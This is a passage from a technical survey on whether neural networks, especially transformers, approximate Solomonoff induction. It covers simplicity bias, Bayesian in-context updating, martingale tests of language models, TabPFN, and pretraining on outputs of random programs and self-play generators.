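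The bound partly answers the objection. It measures complexity by volume from the start, so the conclusion no longer depends on a term that becomes negligible as data accumulate. Bushnaq also suggests that C may grow like a learning coefficient λ times log(1/ε). Setting ε to 1/N would then give the λ log N term that his critic said would dominate. The link to programs is still missing. Establishing it would require showing that a network-based learner predicts as well as any resource-bounded program, up to the program's length plus a constant for simulating the machine.

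Bushnaq states this as a conjecture and thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network would include a family of polynomials. He tried to prove it for transformers with a chain of thought but had trouble stopping unused weights from interfering with the computation. His attempts kept producing a bound in which the program length was multiplied by a factor above 1. If that factor were 2, so that volume fell as 2^(−2K) instead of 2^(−K), the 128-to-1 preference for "repeat 01" would become 16,384 to 1, and the learner could need about twice as much evidence to abandon it.

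### Gradient descent is a local search

All of these results describe a Bayesian learner, which considers every weight setting at once. Gradient descent instead starts from one setting and moves in small steps that reduce the loss. In the discussion with Lucius and Kaarel, Dmitry objects that what a network learns depends heavily on which solutions these steps can reach. He argues that a path of successive modifications has to connect a typical starting point to the final solution, and that the solution with the largest volume may have no such path.

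His example is a version of parity in which the label depends on an unknown subset of the input bits. With 40 input bits there are 2^40 possible subsets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so somewhat more than 40 examples are usually enough to identify the right one, and a computer can find it quickly by solving linear equations. A network trained by gradient descent struggles because a guess that includes most of the right bits predicts no better than chance, so getting closer to the right subset doesn't lower the loss. Lucius agreed that the volume argument leaves this out. *Proof idea* also cites parity as something that Bayesian learning can do and gradient descent cannot.

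There is also evidence that gradient descent and random sampling of weights often differ little in the functions they favour. For a range of standard networks and data sets, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the probability that gradient descent ends at a particular function once it has fitted the training data with the probability of getting that function from random weights that fit the same data. The two were strongly correlated, and the study concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the networks' bias. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that a Bayesian calculation predicted the main trends in their trained networks.

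These findings are compatible with Dmitry's objection, because the comparisons cover only problems that gradient descent managed to fit. Volume is a good guide to which solution the network reaches on such problems, but not to whether gradient descent can find a simple rule when partial progress towards it doesn't lower the loss.

### Tests on transformers

Experiments on transformers give a more mixed picture. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on strings that always obeyed two rules, then gave them prompts that broke one. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt bbaab breaks the ordering rule, but adding one more a balances the counts. The training data contain no such strings, so they do not determine what should follow. A learner that has learned two separate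 simple rules could still apply the unbroken one.

The table shows the share of completions that obeyed the unbroken rule, averaged over five training runs. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network. Chance is the score for choosing every symbol at random.

| Unbroken rule | Other rule, broken by the prompt | Chance | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | String starts with b | 50% | 86% | 45% |
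| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 7% |
| As many a's as b's | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 66% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Parentheses paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 98% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 7% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired | Parentheses paired | 13% | 100% | 98% |

The transformer scored well above chance on the last four languages. On the language of equal a's and b's, it extrapolated better than the LSTM even though its loss on ordinary test strings was slightly higher, so a better fit to the data can't explain the result. It failed on two languages, both of which depend on whether the number of a's is even or odd. On those it also scored below chance on prompts that broke no rule. It had therefore not reliably learned the rule, so these failures are weak evidence of how it extrapolates.

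Mészáros and colleagues also tracked a transformer while it learned a language whose strings are a's followed by an equal number of b's. The transformer first gave high probability to all strings with the a's in front, and only later narrowed these to strings with equal counts. They take this as a sign of simplicity bias because the ordering rule is easier to generate. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is based on one language, and they argued informally that the ordering rule is simpler instead of measuring its simplicity.

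Hong's master's thesis, *Learnability of Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), measured simplicity directly and found no bias towards it. Psychologists have found that people learn a concept more easily if it has a short logical formula. For instance, "big apples and small apples" reduces to "apples", while "big apples and small oranges" does not reduce. To look for a similar effect in transformers, Hong used RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, such as changing every symbol or looking up earlier ones. He enumerated 1,382 distinct tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, kept the shortest program he found for each, and trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on each of 137 tasks.

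Hong found no relationship between the total loss over training and the number of nested operations in the shortest program, although loss should have risen with nesting if simpler tasks were easier to learn. Hong also found no relationship between loss and the total number of arguments in the program. Loss did differ by type of operation, averaging 2.83 for the 125 tasks that required selecting among positions, as attention does, and 1.83 for the 12 tasks that did not.

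The result is weak evidence against simplicity bias. Hong notes that the transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy on every task, so the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference. He also discarded tasks with repetitive outputs, probably including many of the simplest. More fundamentally, he measured how quickly a network learns a task that its training data largely determine, whereas simplicity bias concerns which rule a learner adopts when several fit. The two are related, since a Bayesian learner with a simplicity prior would lose fewer bits on simpler tasks, but a network could show one effect without the other. The thesis does suggest that what counts as simple for a transformer may depend more on which operations a rule needs than on how many.

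### Training directly for short descriptions

If ordinary training does not reliably find the simplest rule, one could add simplicity to the objective by minimising the total description length of the weights and the data. However, it is difficult to choose a code for the weights. A code that uses 16 bits for every weight gives all networks of the same size the same description length, so it does not favour any of them. A more elaborate code may give shorter descriptions to weights with some kinds of regularity but miss other kinds.

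Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, proved that suitable codes for transformers exist. As the network's layers and context grow, the smallest total description length under such a code comes within a constant of the best that any code could achieve, on any data set. In their proof, which resembles Bushnaq's construction, extra tokens at the start of the input store a program, and the layers act as an interpreter that runs it. The code uses one bit for each bit of the program, plus a fixed number of bits for the interpreter.

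That first code gives zero probability to every network that is not built as an interpreter, so it is useless for training. The group therefore designed a second code that can be used with gradient descent. It describes each weight by a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the code length grows with the difference between that distribution and a shared prior, which training also adjusts. A weight that doesn't affect the output can keep the prior's distribution and add nothing to the code length. The shared prior can have several peaks, so many weights can cluster around the same few values without adding much to it. Shaw and colleagues proved that this code is also optimal in the limit if all the layers use the same weights.

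An experiment on parity tested the objective by comparing networks that started from random weights with one whose weights were constructed by hand. All the networks classified the training strings perfectly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | about 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
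| Built by hand | Description length | about 870 | 100% |

The objective ranked the solutions correctly, since the network that generalised had a description more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent did not find that network. In a follow-up on a much simpler network and task, the group identified one likely cause: the shared prior collapsed to a single peak during training and so could no longer reward clustered weights.

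Parity is unusually hard for local search, so other tasks may go better. But the experiment separates two possible reasons for failure that are usually hard to distinguish, a poor measure of simplicity and an optimiser that cannot find the simple solution. A better measure did not help much here because the optimiser could not use it to find that solution.

Li (2026), in *Notes on the Inductive Reasoning Ability of Transformers (approximate MDL perspective)*, proves a guarantee for imperfect optimisation. If training finds a model whose total description length is within C bits of the minimum, its cumulative squared error has a finite limit that depends on C. When a model is trained once and then deployed, a smaller C also reduces the data needed to identify an accurate model. In the parity experiment, the randomly initialised network's description length was about 2.8 million bits above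 that of a solution known to exist. With a gap that large, such a guarantee would barely constrain the network's behaviour on new strings.

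## When a transformer learns from its context, does it update as Bayes' rule requires?

The third of the four tests is whether a learner correctly updates the weights it gives its hypotheses. Nobody can compute the right answer for a mixture of all programs, so researchers mostly test in-context induction on small families of tasks where they can compute it.

### Why log loss leads to Bayes' rule

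Suppose a box holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Someone draws a coin and tosses heads, heads, tails. The first kind gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second kind gives it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the posterior probability of the first kind (its probability given the tosses) is 0.8. The next toss is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works through the same numbers and points out that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The prediction depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

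We can now train a network to predict tosses, using a new coin for every training sequence. The training data do not include the kind of coin, but 68% of the sequences that begin heads, heads, tails continue with heads. The network must output a single probability p for all of these sequences, and its average loss is −0.68 log p − 0.32 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.68. If it instead output 0.8, the more likely coin's probability of heads, its loss would be about 0.06 bits higher per prediction.

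The argument works for any family of tasks. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, write the expected log loss of any predictor as the sum of two terms. One is the loss of the Bayesian predictor, which averages the tasks' predictions by their posterior probabilities. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss in bits from using the predictor's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones. The divergence is zero only if the two predictors agree, so minimising log loss amounts to imitating the Bayesian predictor.

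Grau-Moya and colleagues credit the result to Ortega and colleagues (2019) and state two conditions for it. The network must be able to represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must find that predictor. Both assumptions are modest for two coins, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call them unrealistic for Solomonoff's prior. The test tasks must also come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

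### How closely trained networks match the exact answer

Researchers have checked this result by training networks on tasks with a known exact answer. *TabMosaic* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Garg and colleagues as an early example. The first studies used simple function classes, such as linear functions, with a new function for every training sequence. Later work has used more structured sources and measured the gap in bits.

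Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on the two coins above and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They tested both on sequences from the two coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, and the 0.003-bit gap is well within the measurement error. The first network had therefore learned how much weight to give a few early tosses, as well as how to count them.

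In a harder task, each of 16 labels stood for a pair of hidden values, and each value changed according to its own random rule. The assignment of labels to pairs differed in every sequence, so the network had to infer from the context which labels belonged together. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks had a regret of 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs (0.124). Eight-layer networks trained on four times the data reached 0.040, compared with 0.038 for the exact answer. Capacity and training mattered, as the derivation implies.

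Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the loss does not show that a network computes a posterior internally. Reuter and colleagues tested this more directly by training transformers to output the posterior over a task's hidden variables. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the transformers' results were often close to those of standard Bayesian sampling methods.

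### How many training tasks a network needs

The derivation implies that when training uses a fixed list of tasks, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives all its weight to the tasks on that list, so it cannot learn any other. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers have the same limitation.

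Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. An example consisted of a random point x and a target y, equal to the inner product of w and x plus noise, and a sequence held up to 16 examples. The group trained an eight-layer transformer only on a fixed set of M tasks, then tested it on new tasks. They compared it with two exact predictors. One was the Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the M training tasks. The other was ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights and is the Bayesian predictor for a Gaussian prior over all possible w.

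With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor for the list of training tasks, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, with the change coming between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Below that threshold, more training sequences per task generally made the network more specialised to those tasks. Above it, more sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the specialised predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold only doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32.

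The networks above the threshold solved new tasks because training did not reach the lowest possible loss. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, but that is true only relative to the list of training tasks, since the predictions match those of a Bayesian with a broader prior. Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the behaviour, because the transformer still outperformed a predictor that replaced each task on the list with a cloud of similar tasks. The researchers suspect some implicit form of regularisation. Simplicity bias is a natural candidate, because a Gaussian takes far fewer bits to describe than a list of 32,768 tasks, but the experiment did not measure description length. The new tasks were all linear functions, like the training tasks.

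### Networks trained on synthetic tables

Prior-data fitted networks apply the derivation in practice. The designer writes a program that generates synthetic data sets, and this program serves as the prior. The designer then trains a transformer to predict held-out values in those data sets. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) attributes the method to Müller and colleagues (2022).

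The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. It is trained on tables generated by random structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its causes plus noise. A user supplies labelled rows from a real table and the rows to predict, and the network outputs probabilities in one pass. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists limits of 1,000 rows for the original version and a million for TabPFN-3.

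The developers' report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), claims that TabPFN's second version was the first such model to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. These ensembles of decision trees had been the default for tables for decades. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, on four of eight medical data sets and lower on the other four. Most gaps were small, but XGBoost scored 0.792 to TabPFN-3's 0.759 on one collection of hospital records and 0.819 to 0.792 on another. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which includes the latest release, TabPFN-3.5, reports that TabPFN makes predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

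These results show that a sufficiently varied synthetic prior can be useful on data its generator never produced, but not that TabPFN computes exact posteriors on real tables, where nobody knows the true prior.

### The martingale test of language models

A language model's training text does not come from a known family of tasks, so we cannot compare its predictions with an exact posterior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) instead tests for a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter.

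In the two-coin example, the probability of heads on the fourth toss is 0.68 after heads, heads, tails. Suppose we sample the fourth toss from the predictor's own probabilities, then use it to predict the fifth. The probability of heads rises to about 0.765 if the sampled toss is heads and falls to 0.5 if it is tails. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is again 0.68. A sampled toss carries no information about the coin, so on average it should not change the prediction. This is called the martingale property.

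The group gave language models 50 coin tosses, had them generate either 25 or 100 more, and checked whether the average drifted further than it would for a Bayesian model. Most models passed on the short continuations, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common on the long ones. In a test with 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

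Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. One qualification is that small errors accumulate. A 1% chance of a mistake at each toss gives a 63% chance of at least one over 100 tosses, so the researchers kept most of their tests short. A more basic qualification is that only a Bayesian who assumes that order doesn't matter must satisfy the martingale property. Many lists on the internet have later entries that differ systematically from the earlier ones, and a good predictor of such text should allow for that. The failure still matters to a user who knows that order is irrelevant, for example when the entries are patients in a randomised trial.

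*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) also notes that shuffling the examples in a prompt can change a language model's predictions, which rules out exact Bayesian updating that treats the examples as unordered. But the loss may be small. If a model gave heads a probability of 0.70 after heads, heads, tails and 0.66 after tails, heads, heads, instead of 0.68 both times, it would lose only about 0.001 bits per prediction.

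Neither failure is inherent in transformers. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) explains that TabPFN's attention pattern makes it insensitive to the order of rows. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measured drift directly from language models' probabilities and greatly reduced it with extra training for consistency.

### Gradient descent inside the network

On a rival account, attention layers learn from the prompt by performing steps of gradient descent. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, starts from w = 0, and is given examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. One gradient step of size η on half the squared error changes w to η times the sum of xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is η times the sum of yᵢ(xᵢx). An attention layer without its usual normalisation can compute this by multiplying x by each earlier xᵢ and using the products to weight the yᵢ. Additional layers can perform more steps.

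Raventós and colleagues note that this line of work provided explicit transformer weights for linear regression, but that more experiments were needed to tell whether *trained* transformers match those constructions. The gradient descent and Bayesian accounts are also partly compatible, because the first describes a mechanism and the second describes the resulting predictions. With a suitable penalty on large weights, gradient descent converges to the ridge regression solution, which is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior.

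Bayesian updating and gradient descent make different predictions when the prior has another shape. Suppose every training task has a slope of exactly 1 or −1, with noise of variance 0.25, and the prompt holds one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The example favours a slope of 1 by about 55 to 1, so the Bayesian prediction at x = 1 is about 0.96. Gradient descent in small steps from a slope of zero converges to a slope of 0.5, which fits the example perfectly, so its prediction approaches 0.5.

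Experiments by Raventós and colleagues favour the Bayesian account on this point. With few training tasks, their transformers matched a predictor that was given the list of those tasks, and plain gradient descent on the prompt does not use that list. The transformers also learned the optimal predictor when the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian. A more elaborate form of gradient descent, with the prior built into its features or starting point, could still fit these results.

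Chedid interprets attention itself as Bayesian inference. Each earlier position is a hypothesis about where the relevant information lies. Chedid treats the query (the list of numbers that attention compares with each position's key) as a noisy copy of the correct position's key. With Gaussian noise of the right variance and a suitable prior, the attention weights are exactly the posterior probabilities of the positions, and the output is a posterior mean.

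But one can choose the prior to make this true for any keys, so the result also holds for an untrained network. The result also concerns positions within one layer, not the rules that generated the data. Chedid stresses that a correct mean does not guarantee a correct prediction, because later layers are nonlinear. For example, if a hidden value is equally likely to be −1 or 1, its mean is 0, and squaring that mean gives 0, but the square of the value is always 1.

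### Hypotheses that training leaves out

A network that updates perfectly can still fail on a simple source outside its training family. Suppose the predictor for the 0.8 and 0.2 coins receives tosses of a fair coin. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails tends to move away from zero, so most of its predictions are close to 0.8 or 0.2. Its loss is about 0.32 bits per toss higher than that of a predictor that always gives 0.5, and more tosses don't reduce this gap.

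Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each of 64 labels stood for a pair of independently changing values, with a fixed assignment of labels to pairs, and then scrambled the labels. They calculated that the Bayesian predictor's regret would level off at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the regret was 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer, so the transformer nearly matched the Bayesian predictor even where that predictor was badly wrong.

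Solomonoff's mixture contains the fair coin and every scrambling of the labels, so its total regret on either source would be bounded. A trained transformer averages over the hypotheses its training made available. These can extend beyond the listed training tasks, as they did for linear functions, but need not include every computable rule.

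## Can a transformer be trained to approximate Solomonoff induction?

Training a transformer on the outputs of random programs can bring it closer to Solomonoff induction by widening the range of hypotheses available to it. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in 2024. Two later projects tested whether networks trained on such artificial data can predict real text, images and sound.

### How random programs become training data

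The universal prior is uncomputable, but it can be sampled by flipping coins to generate a program, running the program on a universal machine and recording the output. Each program is a separate task for the network, which sees only the output and learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

Exact sampling could take forever, because some programs never stop running. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limit the length of the programs, the number of steps they run and the length of their output. Strings sampled this way follow a bounded, computable version of the universal prior. As the three limits rise, the bounded prior approaches the universal prior from below.

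Minimising log loss makes a network match the frequencies in its training data, and with more samples these frequencies approach the bounded prior's probabilities. Some programs stop printing early, so the group ignores the loss after the last printed symbol. The target is then the prior with its probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

As with the coins, the argument assumes that the network can represent its target and that training finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the conclusion follows "tautologically" from these unrealistic assumptions. The parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues gives reason to doubt the assumption about training, which missed a simple solution known to exist. The argument also needs unlimited data. In a real sample, almost every long and irregular opening occurs only once, so the network has no frequencies to match, and its own biases determine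 how it generalises.

The group also proved that the programs need not come from fair coin flips. Any computable way of sampling them gives a universal prior if every finite program has a positive probability and that probability shrinks to zero as a program grows without limit. The prior is the same as one produced by fair coin flips on some other universal machine. This is useful because only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything irregular, and a sampler fitted to those programs raised their share to 2.5%. The group did not have time to retrain its networks on the improved data.

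### What the trained networks could predict

The universal machine in the experiments ran BrainPhoque, a language whose seven instructions move along a memory tape, change the number in the current cell, loop and print. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network, each in three sizes and from three random starts. The largest transformer had only six layers. Training lasted 500,000 iterations of 128 sequences each, or 64 million in all.

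They also trained separate networks on two simpler sources. One is a variable-order Markov source, which has an exact Bayesian predictor to compare with. In such a source, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter can vary. For example, the probability might depend on only the last bit if it is 0 but on the last two if it is 1. The exact predictor, context tree weighting, is the Bayesian average over all such sources up to a maximum memory, which was 24 bits in this experiment.

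For the string 0101 and a maximum memory of one bit, there are two hypotheses. The first uses the same counts whatever the previous symbol was, which are two 0s and two 1s. The second uses separate counts for symbols that follow a 0 and symbols that follow a 1, with the string's first symbol treated as if it followed a 0. Both estimate probabilities by adding one half to each count. The first hypothesis gives the whole string a probability of 3/128 and the second gives it 4/128, so if they start with equal weight, their posterior weights are 3/7 and 4/7. The first predicts 0 next with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4, so the weighted average is 9/14, or about 0.64. With a longer memory the number of hypotheses becomes enormous, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them, because it can compute the average for each context from the averages for the two contexts that are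 one bit longer.

On 256-bit sequences from these sources, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence of correct updating over a far larger set of hypotheses than the two coins. But in half of the sampled sources, each bit was independent of the earlier bits, and in most of the others it depended only on the last few, so the average score mainly reflects easy cases.

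The other simple source was the 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues used, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. This time a single network had to learn all of them. Each sequence contained several worked examples of one task, from which the network had to infer the task. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin. Transformers had done badly on most of these tasks in the earlier study, but that study tested them on longer strings than it trained them on.

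Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the BrainPhoque outputs, so the group compared the networks with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. A program with k instructions has a weight of 7^(−k), so the ideal predictor loses at most k × log2(7) bits on its output, or about 84 bits for 30 instructions. The group counted instructions after removing those that cancelled out or had no effect. Networks of every kind had a lower loss than this limit, without access to the programs. They had clearly learned regularities in the outputs, but the result doesn't show that they came close to Solomonoff's predictor. The ideal predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that print the same string, so its true loss may be far below the limit.

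Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the networks they had trained on program outputs on the other two sources. The transformers were slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. The group takes this as a sign that program outputs contain reusable patterns, but the gains are too small to support much more.

### Why the transformers failed on longer sequences

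When the group extended the test sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the transformers' predictions got worse very quickly after symbol 256, on all three sources and at every model size. Their errors were often ten times as large as those of the other networks, among which LSTMs performed best.

Young attributes this failure to the position codes, an explanation he credits to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and Wenliang, 2026). The transformers marked each position with a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values, and their training included only the patterns for the first 256 positions. The Markov sources are the best evidence for this explanation. A source whose next bit depends on at most the previous 24 bits follows the same rule at position 1,000 as at position 100, so the longer sequences add unfamiliar codes and larger counts but don't make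 the problem itself harder. The explanation also fits the sudden drop just after the training length.

Position encodings are a less convincing explanation for the failure on the 15 tasks, because none of the encodings that Delétang and colleagues tried solved the problem. Program outputs can also become harder to predict as they go on, since a late symbol may depend on a longer computation. The 2024 experiments used only one kind of position encoding, so they cannot show how much of the failure it caused.

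Solomonoff induction's guarantee concerns total error over an unlimited sequence. A predictor that matches the Bayesian answer for 256 symbols and then fails has no such guarantee, whatever the cause of the failure.

### Random networks as a source of data

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses random neural networks in place of random programs. Bloem fed random characters through an LSTM with random weights, then fed the output through another random LSTM, and so on. Computation can add structure to a random string, though it cannot add information. For instance, characters begin to recur, so the start of a string helps to predict the rest.

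Bloem proved that repeated passes through suitable networks can imitate a universal machine. A mixture with n + 2 passes has bounded regret relative to what the machine prints in n steps, but the bound grows with every pass. If a random network had a one-in-a-million chance of computing one step of the machine, each step would add about 20 bits to the bound, and a 1,000-step computation would add about 20,000.

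He trained transformers on about 20 million of these artificial sequences, each 512 characters long. He then tested them without further training (zero-shot prediction) on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript and Linux source code. All his models did much better than guessing, which takes 8 bits per character. On the real data they also beat a Markov model fitted to the same 512 characters, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

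The transformers did less well on many artificial tests. One test repeatedly gave six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. A perfect predictor would have a loss of half a bit per character, but the transformers didn't solve it. Bloem concedes that calling his method "universal" is a slight overstatement, and notes that a truly universal model should have no trouble with such a task.

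He also compared his random LSTMs with Grau-Moya's universal machine as a source of training data. The LSTMs gave better results, even though he raised the machine's limits on memory, program length and time by factors of up to 250. One possible reason is that graphics processors can run LSTMs quickly, which allows more computation per training sequence. Another is that random LSTMs may happen to favour patterns like those in text, which would bias them towards the test data.

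When Bloem continued training on Wikipedia or Linux code, the pretrained network converged about a million sequences sooner than a randomly initialized one, though both ended at a similar loss. This saving excludes the 20 million artificial sequences used for pretraining. Excluding them is reasonable only if many later projects reuse the same network.

### A generator that chooses the programs

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to find useful programs. This generator writes programs for a universal machine similar to BrainPhoque, and a learner trains to predict the bytes that the programs print. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights and train on no natural data. Programs can also read random bytes, so a single program can produce many outputs.

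The generator needs a reward that identifies useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues compare two directions of change in the learner's weights. One is the gradient, the direction that changes the loss on the new output fastest. The other is the direction the weights have moved over the second half of training so far, which at round 1,000 means since round 500. The reward is the size of the inner product of the two, with each weight scaled by the optimiser's current step size. Difficulty would be a poor reward, because any program becomes hard to predict if it mixes random bytes into its output.

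An output that the learner already predicts perfectly produces almost no gradient and therefore almost no reward. Pure noise produces a gradient, but that gradient should rarely align with the learner's past progress. The highest rewards should therefore go to programs that extend something the learner has begun to learn. The group chose this reward after trying several others on small models.

A penalty discourages the generator from moving too far from a fixed prior in which every instruction is equally likely. The group also mixes in slightly altered copies of rewarded programs and replays old ones. By the theorem of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the generator can favour some programs without losing universality, as long as every program keeps a nonzero probability. However, universality is lost because program length and running time are limited.

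The table shows the loss in bits per byte on data the learners were not trained on. The learners had one million parameters, and each score comes from averaging the predictions of four of them. "Fixed prior" means programs came from random instructions with no generator. "Shuffled rewards" means each program in a batch received another program's reward.

| Data | Fixed prior | Shuffled rewards | Self-play |
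|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| Images | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Audio (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The DNA file uses only 8 of the 256 possible byte values, and a predictor that assigns equal probability to those 8 scores 3 bits per byte. The fixed prior's learner scored 3.02, which suggests that it learned which values occur and little more, whereas the self-play learner also learned some structure in the sequence.

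Self-play beat the fixed prior on every kind of natural data, but it kept much of its advantage when the rewards were shuffled. On text, it kept about three quarters. Because shuffling removes the link between a program and its usefulness, some of the gain must come from other parts of the procedure, perhaps the altered and replayed programs. The correct rewards made the most difference on images.

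By round 512, the generator had also written programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences (with arithmetic modulo 256). The group drew 164 million programs from the fixed prior, equivalent to more than 53,000 rounds, and found none of these. The universal prior gives such programs positive weight, but too little for a learner with ordinary computing resources to encounter them.

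### How the results scale

Cowsik and colleagues trained models of up to about 25 million parameters and measured how zero-shot loss fell with computing power C. They fitted the formula E + A × C^(−b), where E is a floor that the loss approaches. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times the computing power removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. Loss fell much more slowly with the fixed prior.

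Published exponents for networks trained directly on natural data are often lower than those for self-play. For text, they range from 0.048 to 0.099, compared with 0.123 for self-play. For audio, they range from 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.260 for self-play on 8-bit recordings. The gap is widest for DNA, where they range from 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.435 for self-play. The published exponents are higher for formal mathematics (0.17, compared with 0.129 for self-play) and C source code (0.17, compared with 0.116).

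The exponent measures how quickly the loss approaches its floor, so a learner with a higher exponent can still predict worse. The floor is higher for a learner that has never seen natural data. Self-play cannot teach it which words English uses, for example, so it can learn them only from the text in its context window. The exponents are also imprecise. Two ways of ordering the bytes of the same images gave 0.066 and 0.145, although the group found no appreciable difference in how well the learners predicted them.

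In a further experiment, the group continued training a 24.4-million-parameter self-play learner on natural data and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. The self-play learner converged after 320 million bytes of audio instead of 496 million, and after 421 million bytes of images instead of 588 million. It still needed hundreds of millions of bytes of real data, and its lead in loss had narrowed considerably by the end. These figures exclude the self-play training, as Bloem's did.

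Cowsik and colleagues explain the scaling by distinguishing universal structure, which many sources share, from contingent information about a particular source. If self-play supplies universal structure at a rate that follows a power law, the loss will also follow a power law. They assume this rate without measuring it, so the curves are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it.

The breadth of the transfer is more informative than the exponents. For comparison, the group trained networks on strings from random grammars, a source designed to resemble language. These networks did better than self-play on text and code but much worse on images, music and speech. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small transformers trained on several kinds of natural data also generally transferred poorly to unseen kinds.

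### Learning new tasks from examples

The learner might achieve low loss on a photograph through simple rules, such as predicting that the next byte will resemble the last one, so Cowsik and colleagues also gave it tasks that it had to infer from examples in its context. With enough examples, its accuracy approached 100% on reversing a string, looking up values in an invented dictionary and keeping track of a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). More examples also improved its accuracy at finding the largest or smallest of several bytes and at adding two bytes modulo 256. Networks trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of learning any of these tasks, and those trained on grammars did well only on the dictionary.

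The learner's guesses on addition changed in stages. With no examples it predicted common bytes, and after a few it began copying bytes from the context. When copying failed, it spread its probability widely. After about four examples it got the lower four bits of the sum right, and by eight it had begun to get the upper four right. This resembles Bayesian updating, but nobody computed the exact posterior for comparison.

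These results are the strongest evidence so far that training on programs teaches reusable regularities. They come from small models with a context of 4,096 bytes, and whether the method works at the scale of today's language models is unknown. The group also used loss on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data slightly influenced the training even though the networks never trained on it.

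### What an ideal learner would do with the same data

Young's hierarchical version of Solomonoff induction describes perfect learning from a data set. It learns by shifting weight among universal machines, so training on BrainPhoque outputs would shift weight towards the machines on which short programs produce such outputs.

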